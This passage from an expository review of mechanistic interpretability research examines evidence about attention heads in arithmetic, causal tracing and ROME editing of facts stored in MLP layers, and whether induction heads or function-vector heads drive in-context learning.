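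A direction can also predict a target well but fail to steer the model. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on Pythia models at eight points in their training. The probes predicted the target almost perfectly from the earliest point, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun made each change at only one layer, so a broader intervention might have worked.

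### Translating a head's output into words

A researcher can multiply a single head's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, to see which tokens' logits the head raises most. If that token is "47" after "12+30+5=", the head appears to be producing the answer.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues checked this in Llama-3-8B in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), using 99 sums of three numbers, all of which the model gets right. The table gives some of their results, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

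| Component | How often its favourite tokens include the right answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 18, layer 28 | 45.5% (top three) | 1.000 |
| Head 3, layer 26 | 39.4% (top three) | 1.000 |
| MLP, layer 31 | 56.6% (top five) | 0.990 |
| MLP, layer 20 | 5.1% (top five) | 0.737 |

The two heads ranked highest among the late attention heads on this measure, but the model didn't need either. Both gave more attention to the start-of-text marker than to the three numbers combined (45% against 10% for the head in layer 28, and 59% against 3% for the head in layer 26). The MLP in layer 20 rarely favoured the answer, but removing it did more damage than removing any of the others in the table. An attention map would have been a better guide to which heads mattered here. Head 21 in layer 16 puts 98% of its attention on the first number, and silencing it at the final position cut accuracy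 to 0.192.

A head can contribute to the answer even if accuracy stays at 1.000 when it is removed. Accuracy doesn't fall as long as the right answer still ranks first, however much its lead shrinks, so *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for measures that allow for floors and ceilings. Another head may also compensate for the missing one. Khan and colleagues found a backup head whose removal alone lowered accuracy only to 0.980. After they silenced the main head that carries the third number, removing the backup lowered accuracy from 0.747 to 0.414.

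Projection misleads because it assumes a component acts directly on the output. According to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), many components instead pass their output to a later component that transforms it, or help determine where a later head attends. For these, the favoured tokens are a side effect. Combining the projection with where the head reads from can help. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied models retrieving a fact from a long text. Some heads raised the right answer's logit while drawing mostly on irrelevant passages, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads.

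### Four tests for one head

A head passes better tests than these if removing it harms one kind of task and putting it back repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether we can then conclude that the head carries the operation the task requires, such as "add". The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions came in five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

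To test necessity, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. A head's selectivity was this fall for one family minus the largest fall for any other. Quirke then grouped the five most selective heads for each model and family. Of the 18 groups, 13 were cleanly selective, two were selective but also did broader damage, and three failed.

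**Decodability.** A simple classifier identified a question's family from the selected heads' outputs with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93. But it did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so decodability gave no reason to prefer the selected heads.

Quirke zeroed a head everywhere, then restored its original output within the same prompt, at either the question or the answer. Restoring it everywhere would undo the damage by construction, so the test can show only when the head's output is needed. In Qwen, for instance, restoring the most important arithmetic head at the question repaired 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired all of it. That head seems to support the answer as the model produces it, and is a poor candidate for carrying an instruction.

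To test transfer to another prompt, Quirke copied a head's output from a question that needs one operation into a question that needs another. For example, the source might be "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and the target "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" If the head carries "add", the target's answer should move from 2:00 towards 8:00. Quirke required the top-ranked answer to change, because many disturbances can shift a probability slightly.

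A shift towards 8:00 could have other causes, which the controls are meant to expose:

- In the *same-computation control*, both questions ask for addition but differ in other details. There is no operation to switch, so a similar shift would have to come from something else in the copied output, such as the numbers or the wording.
- In the *same-answer control*, the operations differ but the answers match, as with 3 hours after 5:00 and 2 hours before 10:00. A similar shift here suggests that the effect follows the answer, or a general disturbance, and not the operation.
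- The *random control* makes a change of the same size with no meaningful content. It rules out the possibility that any disturbance that large would have done the same.

Quirke also copied a prompt's own activations back into it, which should do nothing, to check that the procedure itself was harmless.

### The clock-time head

Qwen's clock-time heads looked like the best candidates. Removing the group of five lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other family. This divides the answer's probability by about 6.5 on time questions and by at most about 1.6 elsewhere. Restoring the group's leading head, head 0 in layer 0, at the question's positions repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. So the model uses this head mainly while processing the question, as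 one would expect if the head carries the requested operation.

Copying the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209. The same-computation control raised it by 1.338, so the first increase does not by itself show that the head transferred "add". The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including some that only had the right format. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad context from the prompt. This is unsurprising because a first-layer head's only input is the tokens themselves.

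None of the other heads that the models needed at the question's positions did better.

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the question | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparisons | Head 11, layer 8 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | Head 4, layer 6 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Llama, digits | Head 5, layer 0 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Head 12, layer 25 | 102% | +0.001 |
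| Mistral, comparisons | Head 1, layer 8 | 95% | +0.126, matched by controls |

A few directions within another Qwen head, which respond to questions about order such as "largest" or "earliest", came closest to succeeding. Adding them to the residual stream raised the source's answer by 0.222, and adding them more strongly had larger effects. But adding them did not change the top answer on any of ten closely balanced questions, and same-answer controls moved about as much.

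### Whether the transfer test could have succeeded

A failed transfer is weak evidence against a portable state if the method could not have detected one, so Quirke tested the method on a case where such a state was known to exist. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had shown that averaged head outputs can convey a task learned from examples. Adding such a vector to Qwen raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unstated. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, adding the same vector never worked.

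The second situation is the relevant one, because a subtraction question also states its operation. To test whether the method can override a stated operation, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. In one run, the model stored the operation in a compact form, and the intervention switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs were inconclusive. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect such a state in one of the large models' heads, so the failed transfers do not rule out a portable state.

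Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family had the full transfer test, and each family had just 25 questions built from fixed templates. The transfer figures for heads also lack a complete set of confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 could be noise. Even if it is, the claim that the head carries "add" remains unsupported, because that claim requires the transfer to clearly beat the control.

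Other experiments do find activations that keep their effect when copied from one prompt to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) copied activations in Llama between plain additions and questions about months, weekdays or hours. With activations copied from "5+9", for example, the model could convert the sum, 14, into February. Copying a single head's activation can work too. When Khan and colleagues gave the first-number head in layer 16 its activation from a sum with a different first number, Llama switched to the answer for that number on 98% of prompts. Both experiments transferred a number, whereas Quirke was looking for the instruction to add or subtract, which the models may keep in MLP layers, in the residual stream or across many heads at once.

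## Recalling facts: the claim that MLP layers store them

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" can't have copied the answer from the prompt, so its weights must contain the fact in some form. The usual view is that these weights are in the MLP layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes factual recall primarily to these layers and says that research has validated this. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building MLPs that store facts efficiently, says that probing and editing studies provide strong evidence for this view. Two papers, from 2020 and 2022, developed the view. Later experiments suggest that it combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

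### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer, with its two matrices, does almost the same calculation as looking something up in a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for a vector x is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each kᵢ is a "key", a row of the first matrix, and each vᵢ is the matching "value", a row of the second. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. For instance, one key might respond to phrases about a period of time that end in the word "a", and its value might make "while" more likely.

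Geva and colleagues studied what real keys respond to by sampling ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

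The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top-ranked word was the actual next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two words matched for almost no memories in the first ten layers and for up to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority.

This study is often cited first for the claim that MLPs store facts, but it supports a weaker claim. Geva and colleagues did not remove or change any memory to test its effect on the model's output, so the evidence is correlational. Most of the patterns were also not facts about particular subjects, and a typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every memory in it, so even on this account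 a prediction usually comes from many memories together.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, moved from correlation to intervention. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that restores clean activations, and it runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its activations.
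2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise is large, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation, at one layer and one token position, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the network then carries on from there.

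The tracing effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the run corrupted with noise. If restoring some activation raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability that the noise removed.

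Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

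They also tested whether this recovery needed the MLP layers. They restored a clean state early in the network but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer brought the answer back. Doing the same with the attention outputs had no similar effect.

From these results they proposed that, as the model processes the last token of the subject, MLP layers in the middle of the network recognise the subject and add its properties to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy what is needed to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. The original proposal therefore gave attention a part in recall, though later summaries often leave it out.

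### Editing as confirmation

If an MLP layer stores a fact, we should be able to replace the fact by changing that layer's weights. Meng and colleagues treated the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one fact in three steps.

The key comes first. They run the model on the subject's name after various snippets of random text and average the MLP's internal activation at the name's last token. Next they search for a value v which, as the layer's output at that token, would make the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The search includes a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, they change the matrix:

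W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (k · C⁻¹k)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key j, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k · j). The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it helps keep this change small for other subjects. The edit is "rank one" because it always moves the output along a single direction, Λ, by an amount that depends on the input.

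Meng and colleagues tested this on thousands of false facts. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-2 XL.

| | New answer beats the true one | Same, on paraphrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that he had invented the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. On average, edits also worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

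This inference was reasonable, and better supported than most claims about components, because a prediction from one method held when tested with another. But the agreement was between averages over many facts. The formula's success also doesn't single out MLPs, since any matrix can be treated as this kind of memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from that observation and applies the same edit to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

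### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing agree on individual facts. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is large.

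They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

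Those figures are a little unfair to tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer's failure presumably explains most of the 94.7%, and little variation was left for anything else to predict. The tests with other methods and goals are more informative. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the situation tracing itself creates. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for scores based on paraphrases and on similar subjects.

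Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer where tracing finds no effect because the edit overrides what the other layers contribute. For example, if layers 14 to 18 together add "Seattle" to the residual stream, a strong enough "Paris" from layer 5 can outweigh them without any change to their weights. On this reading, a successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the answer, even if tracing shows that information about the answer passes through other layers.

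The layer that tracing identifies and the layer where an edit works need not be where the model stores the fact. A layer stores a fact if its weights supply what the model needs to get from "Space Needle" to "Seattle". Tracing restores activations, which may contain information that earlier weights supplied. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original one, because the edit adds something new. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where MLP outputs contain factual information, and their results give no reason to doubt that. But the results do undermine using a successful edit to confirm a location.

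### How the measurement changes the map

The tracing results also depend on the experimental setup. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the work on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts. These let them replace the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak almost disappeared and was two to five times lower, depending on the settings.

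Noise hides everything about the subject, while replacement preserves whatever the two subjects have in common, such as being European landmarks, so some of the difference between their results may be legitimate. But Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. They found signs of this in the Mary-and-John task. The name movers in GPT-2 small normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the heads that normally steer them did not properly repair this. After a replacement, the same repair worked. On some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peaks, so Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise always exaggerates them.

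The choice of metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the effect was larger at the last token, as Meng and colleagues' account predicts.

| | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

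The last token dominates clearly only when probability is the measure. Under noise with logit difference, the middle tokens matter more.

The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together, because single layers had small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the whole window, so a sharp peak "at layer 15" may describe ten layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, using logit differences, and trying single layers before windows.

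### Patching through a dormant path

A more specific explanation of why edits work in so many layers comes from research on patching a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. A layer's activation holds many kinds of information, and researchers patch one direction to isolate the part that represents, say, the Eiffel Tower's location. If copying that direction from the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Paris to Rome, it seems to represent the location.

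Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed in a layer that ordinarily contributes nothing. In a simplified version of their example, an MLP has two internal neurons with activations (h₁, h₂). The model's score for Paris over Rome is 1 + 2h₂, where the 1 comes from other parts of the network that have processed the Eiffel Tower prompt. The Eiffel Tower produces the activation (1, 0) and the Colosseum produces (−1, 0). h₁ distinguishes the two landmarks but has no effect on the score. The score does depend on h₂, but h₂ is 0 for both landmarks, so this path is dormant.

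We can now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two neurons. The Eiffel Tower's activation has a component of 1/√2 along the diagonal, and the Colosseum's has −1/√2. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's component with the Colosseum's moves the activation by (−1, −1), from (1, 0) to (0, −1).

| What the researcher does on the Eiffel Tower prompt | (h₁, h₂) | Score for Paris over Rome |
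|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1, so Paris |
| Copies the Colosseum's whole activation | (−1, 0) | 1, so Paris |
| Copies only its diagonal part | (0, −1) | −1, so Rome |

The diagonal patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is off for both prompts. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that this MLP represents the landmark's location, even though swapping its entire activation changes nothing.

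This can happen in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 internal neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction in one such layer for the Mary-and-John task. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. They found effective directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the search can also find directions that the model really uses.

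They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction in an MLP layer switched the model's answer to the one for another subject, while patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

A rank-one edit does almost the same thing as a patch along one direction. Both push the MLP's output in one direction, in proportion to how much of another direction is present in its internal activation. Makelov and colleagues built a one-direction intervention to imitate each of a set of ROME edits, and in layers 20 to 35 the two behaved very similarly. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the imitation stopped working almost completely. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer had stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues saw. But the close match begins just above layer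 18, the layer where Meng and colleagues' edits had generalised best, so it is weaker evidence about the layers central to the original claim.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object mainly to the test of removing the part that doesn't affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' own version of the example, a third neuron carries the signal and is meant to be the genuine explanation, but Wu and colleagues show that its direction also fails the test, losing 80% of its effect. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next step, so good explanations will fail the test along with bad ones.

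They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiments. The direction in the Mary-and-John task changed the model's actual choice only 4.2% of the time, which the critics regard as a failure to find anything. For facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the fitting might only have found a direction that produces that answer.

The objection to the test is correct, but it doesn't affect the other comparison, in which swapping one direction changed the facts the model recalled even though swapping the whole MLP activation did not. Wu and colleagues can reply that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that no agreed definition of the "true" mechanism would settle the matter. They think it unlikely, partly because the directions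 appear even with random weights, and it seems hard to believe that every MLP between two communicating parts of a network contains a pair of cancelling signals.

The label matters little to the question of storage, because on both accounts intervening in a layer can change the answer even when the layer's normal net contribution to it is close to zero. The complaint about fitting to one example also partly applies to ROME, which searches for a value that produces one chosen answer, although Meng and colleagues tested their edits on paraphrases and other subjects.

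### Several layers, and some attention

Recent studies complicate this account. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process a subject before the model can output a fact about it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". Then they tried skipping layers before that point, by passing the representation directly from one layer to a later one and giving the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for processing "Angela Merkel".

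For most facts, the model needed more than one layer but not all of them, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that worked as well. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at one of the necessary steps, wherever the knowledge is stored. Their method skips attention and MLP together in each layer, so it can't separate their effects, but the results count heavily against the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

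Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, separated attention from MLPs by repeating causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had large effects, as Meng and colleagues would expect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model built from Qwen, restoring early attention layers had larger effects. But the recovery hardly weakened in a severing test, which held those attention outputs at their corrupted values, so the two tests disagreed. Choe and colleagues concluded that the severing test was too weak and ran a third. They set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still suited the subject. The results again pointed to attention.

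Early attention in Qwen may identify the subject rather than store facts about it, which would be a simpler explanation. According to the account that Hochman and colleagues summarise, early attention gathers the tokens of a name into its last token, MLP layers then add the subject's properties, and later attention extracts the one needed to answer the prompt. Noise on "The Space Needle" damages every token of the name, so restoring early attention could recover which subject the prompt names, and the MLP layers could then supply its properties. Choe and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Llama to architecture, but the two models also differ in their training data, and nobody retrained a model with one design element changed.

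Part of the uncertainty comes from the methods used to rank a model's components by importance. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on tasks such as choosing names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and found that they disagreed mainly about the MLPs.

There is reasonable evidence for a narrower claim, that in GPT-2 XL and some Llama models, MLP outputs at the subject's last token carry information the model uses to recall facts. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that add noise. It doesn't show that a particular fact is stored in a particular MLP layer, and a successful edit to that layer adds little support for that conclusion. The evidence also doesn't support crediting recall to MLPs instead of attention, because even in the standard account the model needs attention both to identify the subject and to fetch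 the answer.

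## Learning from examples in the prompt: the claim that induction heads produce it

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can answer "Cairo", even though nothing in the prompt states the task. The best-known explanation attributes most of this ability to induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made the main case for this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), where they also graded the strength of their own evidence.

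### Two measures and one mechanism

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. In few-shot tests, they put several solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new question, and measure how often the model answers correctly. They also compare the model's loss at different positions in ordinary text, because a model usually predicts later tokens better than earlier ones when it has more context.

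Olsson and colleagues mostly used the second measure. Their score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. It was about 0.4 nats in their trained models, so the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. This score doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating the two measures as interchangeable.

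An induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The earlier head copies information about the first "Mrs" to the position of "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends from the current token to the one that followed it the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't use what it has learned about language to predict them.

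Copying random tokens is a very different task from naming the capital of Egypt. The hypothesis is that the same heads, or similar ones, also match loosely, finding something that resembles the current token and predicting something similar to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

### Six lines of argument

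"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context score rose abruptly, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if an induction head depends on an earlier layer. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models mainly became better at predicting repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

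The two changes could coincide because they have a common cause. For example, the models might learn at that point how to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so the two changes may have been further apart in time than they looked.

To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector called a key from the earlier one. In the "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes a mixture:

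new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The value of s, a number between 0 and 1, is learned separately for each head. Each key can now contain information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer needs a helper in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this design did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that a mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens causes the jump. However, smeared keys make such pairs available to every head, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of induction heads.

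The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation. In small models with only attention layers, nearly all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also lowered the score in small models with MLP layers. However, some of the learning in those models might depend on attention and MLP layers working together, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. The paper includes no ablations of its full-scale models.

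The other three arguments are less direct. First, in a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in a translation of the sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Second, they argued from the weights of small models that an induction head must improve later predictions at least somewhat. Third, they thought the same mechanism was probably at work in large and small models because the two looked alike on all their measurements.

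The table gives their own overall ratings.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

People usually cite the paper for the claim that induction heads produce most of the learning from examples in the prompt in large models. The "medium" rating for that claim rests on the coincidence in timing. The paper rated the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence about large models, and the remaining arguments offer only plausibility or analogy. It was therefore more cautious than many later summaries of it.

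### Function-vector heads

Performance on few-shot tasks may depend on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. The averaged outputs of function-vector heads, called function vectors, can convey a task to a model. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They scored heads for the function-vector role in three steps:

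1. They averaged a head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving a country's capital.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts for that task, so that the examples no longer showed what to do.
3. They put the average output into the model as it read a shuffled prompt, and measured how much more strongly it predicted the right answer.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads for function vectors did not overlap with the top 2% for induction. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the model's heads. Removing "induction heads" could therefore impair learning from examples in the prompt because some of those heads also carry function vectors.

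Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

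The ranking was different on the loss-based measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank in larger models. Olsson and colleagues' claim could therefore hold for their measure but not for few-shot tasks.

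The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and testing, but didn't remove it. Other heads may also have made up for the missing induction heads, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. Induction heads may therefore contribute something, but neither point shows that they contribute most.

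In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads can hardly explain the early gains. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this claim about how function-vector heads originate requires changing how a model trains.

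### Adding copying practice

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, giving a model more practice at copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with Bi-Induct, a method that mixes short snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded a natural text half the time, and this rate fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens backwards or mixed the two directions. Models with and without snippets used the same amount of computation.

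In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and spread to slightly more heads, but few-shot results hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3% on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for the model trained on natural text alone. The natural-text model did clearly better on 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing or transforming words.

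Sabry and Belz say the snippets reliably increase induction activity, but their measurements show the reverse at 1 billion parameters. The model trained on natural text had the higher early peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with six in the model trained on forward copying. The worse few-shot results at that size therefore don't show that more induction fails to help. The evidence that it fails to help comes from the two smaller sizes, where induction did increase. The snippets also displaced natural text, and every model trained with them was worse at predicting ordinary text.

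They then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward copying: induction heads removed | Forward copying: random heads removed |
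|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on snippets depended less on their top induction heads, perhaps because they had more backup heads. A high induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on a head. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% gain, which suggests that these figures are noisy.

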